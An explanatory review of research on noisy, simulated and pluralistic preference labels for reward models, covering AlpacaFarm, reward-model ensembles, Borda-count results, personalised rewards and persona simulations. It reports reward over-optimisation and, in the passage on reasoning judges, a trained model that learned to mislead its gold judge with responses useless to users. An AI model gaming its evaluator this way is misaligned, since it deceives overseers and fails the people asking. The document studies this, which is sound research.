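With LLaMA, ordinary DPO made the model worse than its starting point. The vote-based target raised the win rate by 22.7 points, but the constant target raised it by 19.4, so most of the improvement came from avoiding extreme targets. With Pythia, the constant target was harmful, and the vote-based target performed about the same as ordinary DPO. The vote-based target had the highest win rate of the three for both models, although its lead over the next best was small given the uncertainty. After a correction for response length, its lead over the constant target with LLaMA was 4.4 points, with much smaller reported errors.

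Reddit votes are real opinions, but readers vote on each comment separately, so 15 votes for one and 14 for another don't mean that 29 people compared the two. The votes also leave out everyone who read a comment and didn't vote.

A single score per response can't represent why people split, even when the soft label is accurate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses soft labels to learn several reward functions rather than one, so that the share of functions scoring response A above response B can match the share of annotators who prefer A.

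Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use one model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response, as Zhang and colleagues did. They prove that a record of which response won can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged. They therefore add two rough labels per response, recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. They report that this improves both the reward models and the language models tuned with them on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The extra labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the estimated spread of opinion depends on models' judgments as well as people's votes.

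## Simulated annotators checked against people

The GDPO experiments relied on a language model's judgments throughout. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared such judgments with people's. They built a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators, and randomly flipped some labels to make it behave more like people. They also trained models on human labels and checked whether the results matched those from simulated labels.

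The simulated annotators were meant to save money. Human labels cost about $300 per 1,000 pairs and simulated ones $6, so researchers could test a new training method in the simulator and pay for human labels only if it looked promising. This works if the simulator ranks training methods in the same order as human labels would, even if the models trained in it are poor.

### Thirteen annotators and a coin toss

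The simulator represents disagreement between people with a mixture of 13 annotators, each a prompt for an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use DaVinci-003. The prompts differ in format, the number of worked examples and how many pairs the model judges at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts also include an instruction to prefer long or short responses.

To represent the inconsistency of a single person, the researchers reversed 25% of the simulated annotators' labels, chosen uniformly at random. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which contradict the original label half of the time. This also halved the cost, because they didn't have to buy the labels that a coin would replace.

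Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also labelled pairs for comparison. The researchers selected 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates, all of whom had agreed with them on more than 70% of the questions in a qualification test. The table compares the crowdworkers with three versions of the simulator. "Variability" is how often one label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. The 58% is calculated from the 65% above it.

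| Annotators | Agreement with the majority of three people | Variability | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | about 58% | 0.43 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No |

A single GPT-4 prompt agrees with people about as often as another person does, so by that measure it is a good substitute. But its answers almost never vary, unlike people's. Human variability is about halfway between that of the 13 simulated annotators with label flips and without them, so these figures alone are not a reason to prefer the noisy version. The reason for adding flips came from the training results.

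### When a higher reward means a worse model

A reward model only approximates the annotators' preferences. Training a language model towards higher rewards improves its responses at first. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, because the language model has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Dubois and colleagues tested three methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Expert iteration fine-tunes the language model on responses selected this way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, updates the model in many small steps towards higher reward. All three started from LLaMA 7B, a small language model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses.

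With human labels, the win rate against DaVinci-003 rose and then fell as optimisation continued. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps. Choosing the best of 1,024 responses gave a win rate of 50.7%, no better than the 51% from choosing the best of 16. The noisy simulator produced the same rise and fall. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, although people had ranked PPO higher, so a researcher relying on that simulator would have chosen the worse method and trained for far too long.

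Each of these tests used the same source of preferences to label the data and judge the results, except that the noisy simulator judged without its label flips. The rising GPT-4 curve therefore shows that the responses kept scoring well with GPT-4 as the judge, but people might have stopped liking them much earlier.

Flips plausibly matter because noisier labels make the reward model's errors larger. Its score for a response is the response's true quality plus some error, and the highest of 1,024 scores is likely to include a large error in the response's favour. Randomly flipping 25% of 10,000 labels leaves at most as much information as 2,500 clean ones, because the flipped labels can't be identified.

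Larger errors alone don't make quality fall, though. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the top-scoring response still gets better on average as n grows, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the reward model must badly overrate some kinds of poor response. Random flips don't favour any kind of response, but they leave the reward model with less evidence that these responses are poor.

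### One symptom, several possible causes

Dubois and colleagues tested label flips and multiple annotators separately, using best-of-n sampling, to find out which caused the over-optimisation. The effect was strongest with both. It also seemed to appear with the single GPT-4 prompt plus flips, but not with the 13 annotators alone. The flips were therefore the main cause, and differences between the simulated annotators were not enough to produce the effect.

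The researchers present it only as a hypothesis that people's inconsistency causes over-optimisation in real data. The main problem is how they chose the 25% flip rate. They tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and kept the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. They didn't show people the same pairs twice to measure how often they changed their minds. Because they tuned the simulator to reproduce the human pattern, the match is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

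Judging by the published variability figures, human inconsistency may not be the only cause of over-optimisation. Suppose each simulated label independently has a 20% chance of differing from the simulator's usual answer. Variability would then match the published values of 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with 25% flips. Under the same assumption, flipping about 11% of labels would match the human figure of 0.35, and flipping 17.5% would exceed it, at 0.39. Yet flipping 17.5% did not produce over-optimisation. Human labels probably contain something else that contributes to over-optimisation, and the extra flips made up for its absence from the simulated labels. This calculation is rough, and the researchers tested only four flip rates.

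One possible explanation is that people's mistakes follow a pattern, which a reward model can learn. The crowdworkers preferred the longer response in 62% of cases and the one with a list in 69%. For the simulated annotators, the figures were 64% and 63%. These two preferences are too similar across the groups to explain the difference, but people may share others that nobody measured.

Uniform flips also make labels equally noisy on easy and close comparisons, whereas the small study that repeated comparisons after three days found that people are less predictable on close ones. For example, the instructions for crowdworkers include a prompt to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?", with one response that paraphrases it and another that answers it. Hardly anyone who read the prompt would choose the answer, yet the simulator reverses this label as often as it does for two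 nearly identical responses.

Disagreement among language models might be a better guide to where to add noise, since the texts that models disagreed about in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tended to be the ones people disagreed about. But *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) argues that models reproduce people's uncertainty poorly, and cites other work in which they were generally poor at predicting human disagreement. Neither paper is about preference labels. The makers of a simulator could use the models' disagreement to decide which labels to flip, but they would still need several human labels per pair to check the result.

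The balance between variability across annotators and variability within each one is also uncertain. The 13 annotators differ mainly in which OpenAI model they use, so much of their disagreement reflects differences between models, and little of it represents disagreement between groups of people with opposing values. Verdicts from newer judges also seem to vary more between judges than when the same judge repeats a comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated verdicts from one judge matched 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges matched 76% of the time. A simulator built from such judges would have too little inconsistency within each annotator, and flipping some labels is a crude but easy way to add it.

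### Ranking methods and training models

The simulator was meant to rank training methods, and its main result is a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That figure includes models trained elsewhere, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which differ so much in quality that almost any sensible judge would rank them correctly. Without these models, the correlation is 0.94.

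Even the 0.94 figure overstates the evidence, because it is based on six models, two of which learned only from example responses and used no preference labels. The other four methods (PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and fine-tuning on the preferred responses) ranked in the same order with simulated and human labels, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a reader might infer from 0.98. DPO did as well as PPO in the simulator, with a win rate of 46.8%, but the researchers never trained it on the human labels, so the study doesn't show whether DPO results carry over.

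Training settings carried over from simulated to human labels less well than the rankings of methods did. In PPO, the best penalty for drifting from the starting model was ten times as large with human labels (0.02) as with simulated ones (0.002). A researcher can use the simulator to choose a method, but has to tune its settings again on human data.

Dubois and colleagues also tested whether people would like the responses of a model trained on simulated labels. Crowdworkers compared responses from several models with those from DaVinci-003.

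| Labels used for PPO | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Win rates in this study have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the noisy simulator's labels brought no measurable improvement, while GPT-4's brought a clear one. The researchers describe a trade-off between faithfulness and performance, in which a simulator that reproduces over-optimisation is better for comparing methods but trains worse models. They recommend the noisy version for research and a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use.

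Someone choosing between these two simulators does face a trade-off, but more variable labels don't always train worse models. Human labels varied more than three times as much as GPT-4's and trained the best model of all. A model's quality depends on how much the labels reveal about the preferences of the people who will judge it. The noisy simulator doesn't imitate those preferences very faithfully, though it is better at imitating how training goes wrong. A complete imitation of human labels would have trained a model about as good as the one trained on the real labels, but the simulator's model fell 12 points short.

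The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the flips, because moving from the GPT-4 prompt to the noisy simulator adds both flips and labels from ChatGPT and DaVinci-003. A model trained on the 13 annotators without flips would have separated the two effects.

### Perfect labels and human ones

Other researchers use simulated annotators that never make mistakes. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) at Apple tested this practice in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Each task comes with a formula that scores any movement. The simulated annotator compared two clips and always chose the one with the higher score. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer.

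In the first round, before the figure had learned anything about the tasks, people and the formula labelled the same pairs of clips. Their labels matched on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. People often chose ties and the formula never did, which accounts for some of the mismatches.

In the next table, a score of 1 means the figure performed as well as one trained directly on the formula. The upper rows come from a separate test after one round of labels, and the lower rows cover the long stretch of training after the tenth and last round.

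| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round | Formula | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Formula | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at the start, when the clips were still close to random flailing. The researchers think people helped by calling many pairs a tie, while the formula named a winner however small the difference. The two sources then did about equally well for most of the labelling period, but the formula's labels did better after the last round.

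Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide the figure once its movements come close to the goal. But by then people agreed with each other more, with Fleiss's kappa up from about 0.1 to 0.45, so random error is an unlikely explanation for the gap. They may instead have agreed on a different goal from the formula's. In one example, the figure trained on human labels for "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground. The formula would penalise that if it defines walking more strictly. Because the final score also came from the formula, the labels derived from it had an advantage.

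The experiment also tested whether to keep only pairs on which people agree. After one round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave scores of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 on the three tasks, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for 100 random pairs. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst scores on every task. High-agreement pairs are often the easy ones, so dropping the rest probably removed useful comparisons along with the noise. The numbers don't transfer to language models, because open-ended text can't be scored with a written formula as movement can. Still, the result is a reason not to filter for agreement without testing the trained model.

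Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) made a closer comparison for language models in *The Paradox of Preference*. They used DPO to train two versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on about 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. One version was trained on the visitors' labels and the other on GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the same pairs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the starting model scored 6.753, the version trained on human labels scored 6.722, and the version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 6.994.

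GPT-4's judgements might favour a model trained on labels from the closely related GPT-4 Turbo, so three human annotators also compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels in 63 cases and the other in 46, with 51 ties. This is in line with the MT-Bench result, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight if the models were equally good.

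Three further results make it doubtful that the labels were responsible. DPO's β, which limits drift from the starting model, was 0.1 in this comparison. When the researchers lowered it to 0.00625 for the human labels, the score rose to 7.184, above the 6.994 for GPT-4 Turbo's labels, for which they didn't tune β. Changing this one setting therefore had a larger effect than changing the annotator. When they reversed 75% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the score fell only to 6.984. If training on mostly wrong labels gives almost the same score, the test can't detect a modest difference in label quality. Under another loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), the human labels scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, by 5.484 to 5.125.

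This result is hard to compare with AlpacaFarm's, where PPO on human labels beat PPO on GPT-4 labels by five points. AlpacaFarm's human labels came from crowdworkers who had passed a test of agreement with the researchers, and the same kind of crowdworker judged the final models. The Chatbot Arena labels came from visitors with their own questions and standards, and three company annotators judged the results. Human labels have an advantage when the judges are similar to the labellers, so a developer who wants to know whether model labels can replace human ones should have the model's intended users judge the results.

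### Later experiments without people

Many later experiments used simulated annotators without comparing them with people. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels as their gold reward model. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed. The gold model later scored the tuned language models as well.

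They proposed training five reward models on the same labels with different random starting points. Where the five disagree about a response, at least one must be wrong, so training should be cautious. They tried three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R₅:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + R₅) / 5
- Worst case: the lowest of the five
- Uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty

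In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the two cautious versions did not. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without noise and 75% with it. In PPO, the cautious versions also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited its performance.

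Coste and colleagues justify flipping 25% of labels on the grounds that human annotators often disagree at about that rate or more. But a disagreement rate is not an error rate, since flipping about 15% of each annotator's labels would make two annotators disagree on 25% of pairs. Flipping 25% produces disagreement towards the noisy end of the human range they cite.

Coste and colleagues explain in their appendix that they also used noisy labels to bring out over-optimisation, which was hard to see in best-of-n sampling with the computing power they had. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found over-optimisation with clean labels from a gold reward model, and some of Coste and colleagues' own reward models showed it without noise too. The smooth GPT-4 curve in AlpacaFarm therefore doesn't mean that consistent labels prevent over-optimisation. Stronger optimisation or a weaker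 reward model might have revealed it.

Randomly flipped labels are a favourable test for an ensemble. Each of the five models fits the random errors slightly differently, so the models disagree where the labels give them too little information. If annotators share a habit, such as preferring long responses, all five models will learn it and agree. The experiment shows that ensembles help against errors that average out, but human annotators' errors may not average out.

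The design is still in use. *PORT* (2026), which proposes weighting tokens differently in preference optimisation, tests the method on AlpacaFarm with a gold reward model and flips 30% of the labels to simulate noisy annotators.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also used a gold-standard judge but did not flip any labels. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with its sampling randomness turned off. It rated about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those ratings. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then used each smaller judge to train language models and had the gold judge score those models' responses.

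All the language models trained with the immediate judges over-optimised. They got nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Annotator inconsistency could hardly have been the cause, because no labels were flipped and the gold judge was set to answer consistently. The small judges' own mistakes were enough to cause over-optimisation.

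Agreement with the gold judge was also a poor predictor of how useful a judge would be for training. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 with the gold judge, slightly higher than the 0.859 of a reasoning judge with 4 billion. Yet training with the smaller reasoning judge led to much higher scores from the gold judge. As with the GPT-4 prompt in AlpacaFarm, agreement on a fixed set of responses doesn't show what will happen when a model is trained to produce responses that score well.

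Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of the best-scoring models trained with reasoning judges and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge with responses that were useless to the person asking. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, and it also did well on a public benchmark with a different language model as judge. The reasoning judges had passed the usual test, because the gold score kept rising throughout training. But this set-up counts a response as good if the gold judge scores it highly, so the scores could not reveal the failure.

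## Simulated groups that want different things

The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm disagreed mainly because researchers had flipped some of their labels. Other researchers simulate annotators who make no mistakes but have different goals. Since the researchers assign these goals, they can check how well a reward model serves each annotator.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the goal an annotator was told to judge by, the day of the week or a momentary lapse. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. A reward model trained on everyone's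 labels learns to favour answers that leave the grant out, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

### How pooled labels pick a winner

Suppose 60% of users rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare all three pairs equally often. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
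|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels scores B highest, 0.31 points above A and 1.55 above C. It predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this compromise always ranks responses by the sums in the last column. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof rests on what happens when the training loss reaches its minimum. Without any penalty on large scores, the following then holds for every response A:

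Σ_c σ(r_A − r_c) = Σ_c P(A preferred to c)

The left side is the sum of A's predicted chances of beating every other response c, and the right side is the sum of its actual win shares. The left side rises with A's score, so a response with a larger sum of win shares must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each response any score. If no finite scores minimise the loss, as when one response wins every comparison, the theorem also needs a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models see few comparisons per prompt and have to generalise across prompts, so their rankings may differ from the Borda ranking.

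Which response scores highest can depend on how pairs are drawn. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which some responses come up more often than others. A response's Borda score is then its average chance of beating a response drawn the same way. In the example, A overtakes B if C makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn, so the order of A and B depends on how often the language model writes C, even though C is nobody's favourite. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, because several paraphrases of one answer count as several opponents.

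Taking a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the winner to A, which beats both B and C. How developers merge labels can therefore determine which response the model learns to write, as well as how confident the reward model is.

B may be the right choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, and that critics think this rewards blandness.

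Which response does the most good overall depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two populations choosing between two responses. In one, half the people gain 3 points from the second response and half lose 1, so that response is better on average. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it is worse. The labels split evenly in both populations, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

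The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, A would come first.

Random errors don't have this effect on the ranking. Reversing 25% of the labels at random would change the three sums to 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7, which are closer together but in the same order. With enough data, a model can still recover the ranking that clean labels would have given, but more data doesn't resolve a conflict between goals.

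### Hiding the goal

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theorem on made-up options numbered from 0 to 1, with two equally common types of annotator. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number to both types. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth twice its number to one type and nothing to the other. Every option's average value is therefore its number, so option 1 is the best on average. But its Borda count is only 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45, while options just below 0.8 get almost 0.9. The trained model's scores closely followed the Borda count. A distributional model, which predicts a range of values for each option, correctly predicted a wide spread for options from 0.8 upwards.

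They then used Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Even after the two halves were pooled, the reward model could infer the goal from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To create a real conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite goal.

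They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which a reward model scores the harmful response above a safe one. The cautious models in the table are distributional models that score each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range.

| Labels | Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
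|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since the two distributional models had higher jailbreak rates (30.5% and 32.1%) than the ordinary one when judged by their average predictions. Caution helps because the models predict a wide range for a response that is helpful but harmful, and the bottom of that range is very low.

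The researchers also measured how much of the variation in value the text of a response could explain. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both. Such a drop could warn a developer that the labels mix different goals. But some of it may come from ordinary disagreement in the combined data rather than the planted conflict, because GPT-3.5 matched the human labels only 63% of the time even when it judged by the same goal. The researchers didn't tune a language model with these reward models, so the jailbreak rates describe the reward models' scores rather than a chatbot's behaviour.

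### Learning each user's taste

A reward model that knows something about the user doesn't have to compromise. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built one that reads a few of a user's labelled pairs and condenses them into a short list of numbers, z. It then scores each response with z as an extra input. Training maximises

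log P(label | pair, z) − KL(q(z | the user's labels) ‖ p(z))

The first term improves predictions of the user's labels. The second penalises the model when its estimate of z, written q, is far from a simple starting distribution p. The model never learns which group a user belongs to.

The researchers simulated the users. In the "Pets" data, two users agree on the best and worst of four kinds of animal but disagree on the order of the middle two. The researchers built the other datasets from UltraFeedback, which scores each response on four qualities. In the simpler version, one user always chooses the more helpful response and the other always chooses the more honest one. A harder version has four users, one for each quality. The researchers removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed or had no preference.

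The table shows how often models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted a user's choice.

| Data | Ordinary reward model | Distributional model | With z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs that divide the users | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

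The filtering made much of the gain possible. If two users choose opposite responses on every pair and label equally often, a model that can't tell them apart is right half the time. In the Pets data, knowing the user adds 37 points on pairs the users disagree on, but only 5 when the pairs they agree on are included.

Because the researchers knew which group each simulated user belonged to, they could calculate the best score a pooled model could achieve and check whether z separated the two types of user, which it did. They could also vary the error rate separately from users' goals, which nobody could do with real annotators. When they reversed 25% of the labels that the model used to estimate z, it still beat the pooled models. At 50%, these labels carried no information about the user, and the model did no better than an ordinary reward model.

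### Looking for the same differences in real people

Poddar and colleagues said they made their own data because realistic preferences from diverse users weren't available at scale. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, have since applied a related method to simulated and real users. Their reward model has a part that all users share and an adjustment for each user, so they can measure how much accuracy falls without the adjustments.

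The simulated data had 60 users, each with fixed likes and dislikes, and 14,400 preference pairs. For 37% of distinct pairs of responses, at least two users made opposite choices. In one run, a single reward function for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, and a separate function for each user predicted 91.1%. Across four runs, a user's own function predicted that user's choices about 40 percentage points more accurately than another user's function did.

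With real people, this advantage was about zero. The researchers used data from PRISM and Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from five countries. From Community Alignment they used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part of the model improved accuracy by about 3 points over an existing reward model, but the individual adjustments added nothing, even for people with more than 250 pairs or when they removed the penalty that kept the adjustments small.

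Lack of data doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong individual preference with the number of labels PRISM has. Real preferences may be weaker, or may change with the topic. The method can also only combine features that an existing reward model represents, and people may differ on features it doesn't represent. Eldagla and colleagues therefore don't conclude that people have no individual preferences, but their result does show that success with simulated groups is poor evidence that a method will work on real users.

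### Do simulated people disagree as real people do?

Some researchers try to make simulated users more realistic by giving a language model a description of a person. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 such descriptions from US census records, adding personality traits, values and quirks. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a general answer and then rewrote it to suit one persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the persona's preference. A model playing the persona chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

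In the human check, 80 people each pretended to be one of 20 personas. Their agreement with GPT-4 was high, with kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This shows that GPT-4 and people draw similar conclusions from the same description, though a real person who fits the description might choose differently.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with the individuals they were meant to copy. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on pairs from Anthropic's dataset, choosing A, B or neutral. The researchers showed language models one to eight of a person's earlier judgments, sometimes with the person's spoken reasons, and had the models predict that person's other choices.

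Without examples, the models were right 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. The recommended set-up, which used eight examples with reasons, raised these figures to 58.1% and 55.8%. Across all set-ups, a person's own examples worked better than someone else's, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models learned something about individuals.

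The models learned little about how those individuals disagree with others. When a person departed from the majority, the models predicted the right label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among three options. Overall, always predicting a person's most common label worked about as well as the simulation. Some of the shortfall may come from people's own inconsistency, which the researchers didn't measure, and the language models they used are no longer the best available.

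Similar problems arise with real choices between options that have several features. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six published political studies with simulated respondents. The studies were conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles, such as two election candidates, whose features vary at random. The researchers gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of one real participant and the same profiles to choose from. They tested five language models across 13 set-ups.

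In every set-up, the simulated respondents chose profiles with each feature about as often as the real respondents did, but this test is easy to pass. Suppose each profile has one of two versions of a feature, and people choose profiles with one version 55% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%, which is well within the allowed difference.

The models did worse on stricter tests:

- None met the threshold for matching individual choices in any set-up where the researchers could check.
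- Their estimates of how much a feature mattered were often off by more than 5 percentage points, about the size of a typical effect in such experiments.
- Differences between subgroups were less accurate still.
- For many estimates, switching to another language model changed the result by more than sampling error would.

The models may also have seen the published findings during training, so they could do worse on a new study.

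Describing personas in more detail may not make their simulated preferences more realistic. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), personas with no distinguishing features produced much the same preferences as personas with detailed demographics and personalities. The gap between simulated and real preferences widened as the material became more complex.

### What invented groups leave out

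When researchers define the groups, the data contains only the disagreements they thought of. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used simulated people, found that 27 aimed to represent an unspecified "general population" and only 22 discussed whether their personas were representative.

Simulated users are also more decisive than real ones. A simulated user who cares only about honesty judges every pair on honesty, while a real person may weigh honesty against helpfulness differently for each question. Poddar and colleagues dropped pairs on which all their users were undecided, but the annotators in He and colleagues' study chose neutral in 31.1% of helpfulness judgments and 43.9% of harmlessness judgments. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral in one also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.73). Annotators may therefore differ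 consistently in how readily they take a side, a difference that is missing from groups defined only by their goals.

Researchers could instead base simulated groups on people's recorded choices, for example on patterns in MultiPref's individual labels. The simulated users would then have tastes that real people hold, in realistic proportions, and researchers would still know which group each one belonged to.

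## Raising the noise rate step by step

Simulated groups let researchers decide who disagrees and why. Other experiments vary only the share of wrong labels and plot model quality against this noise rate. Gao and colleagues produced the best-known curves for language models, using a method they adapted from robotics.

### Simulated teachers for robots

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots to walk on two or four legs, press a button and sweep an object. Simulated annotators, or "teachers", provided the labels by comparing clips using a formula for the true reward, as in Metcalf and colleagues' study. The ideal teacher makes no mistakes, and the other five each differ from it in one way.

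| Teacher | How it departs from the ideal teacher |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs are the least predictable |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its labels at random |
| Skip | Gives no label when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

Changing one habit at a time shows the effect of each. The two learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the ideal, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the Stochastic and Mistake teachers. On the four-legged robot, labels from the Skip and Equal teachers worked better than perfect labels. This fits what Metcalf and colleagues later found, that early in training, human labels, which included many ties, worked better than labels from a formula.

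The design can't show whether the kind of error matters or only the number of errors, because the Mistake teacher is wrong on 10% of pairs, while the Stochastic teacher's error rate depends on how far apart the rewards are in each task. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning every kind of noise to the same rate.

They also dropped the Myopic, Skip and Equal teachers as unrealistic for text. That is fair for the Myopic teacher, since people don't usually judge a text by its last lines. Dropping the Equal teacher, which allows ties, is harder to defend. Many projects forbid ties, but He and colleagues found that annotators often choose "neutral" when they are allowed to.

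### Three kinds of noise at one rate

Gao and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant in Anthropic's dialogues. For each task they fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on example responses. This starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped them at random into four pairs. The much larger gold reward model determined the correct label for each pair. The researchers added noise to the labels, trained the starting model on them with DPO, and used the gold model to compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's.

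They made noise in three ways. One was uniform flips, and the other two depend on the gold scores:

- **Stochastic noise:** the sigmoid rule, by which the better response wins with probability σ(gap / γ). The gap is the difference between the two gold scores, and a larger γ makes the choices more random.
- **Gaussian noise:** each gold score gets a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation δ, and the response with the higher resulting score wins.

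Gaussian noise represents the errors of an imperfect reward model that labels pairs in place of people. For uniform flips, the researchers could set the noise rate directly. For the other two types of noise, they took 1,000 examples and raised γ or δ in steps of 0.01 until the share of wrong labels reached the target. On summaries, a noise rate of 20% required a γ of 0.9 or a δ of 1.55, and a rate of 40% required a γ of 3.9 or a δ of 6.5.

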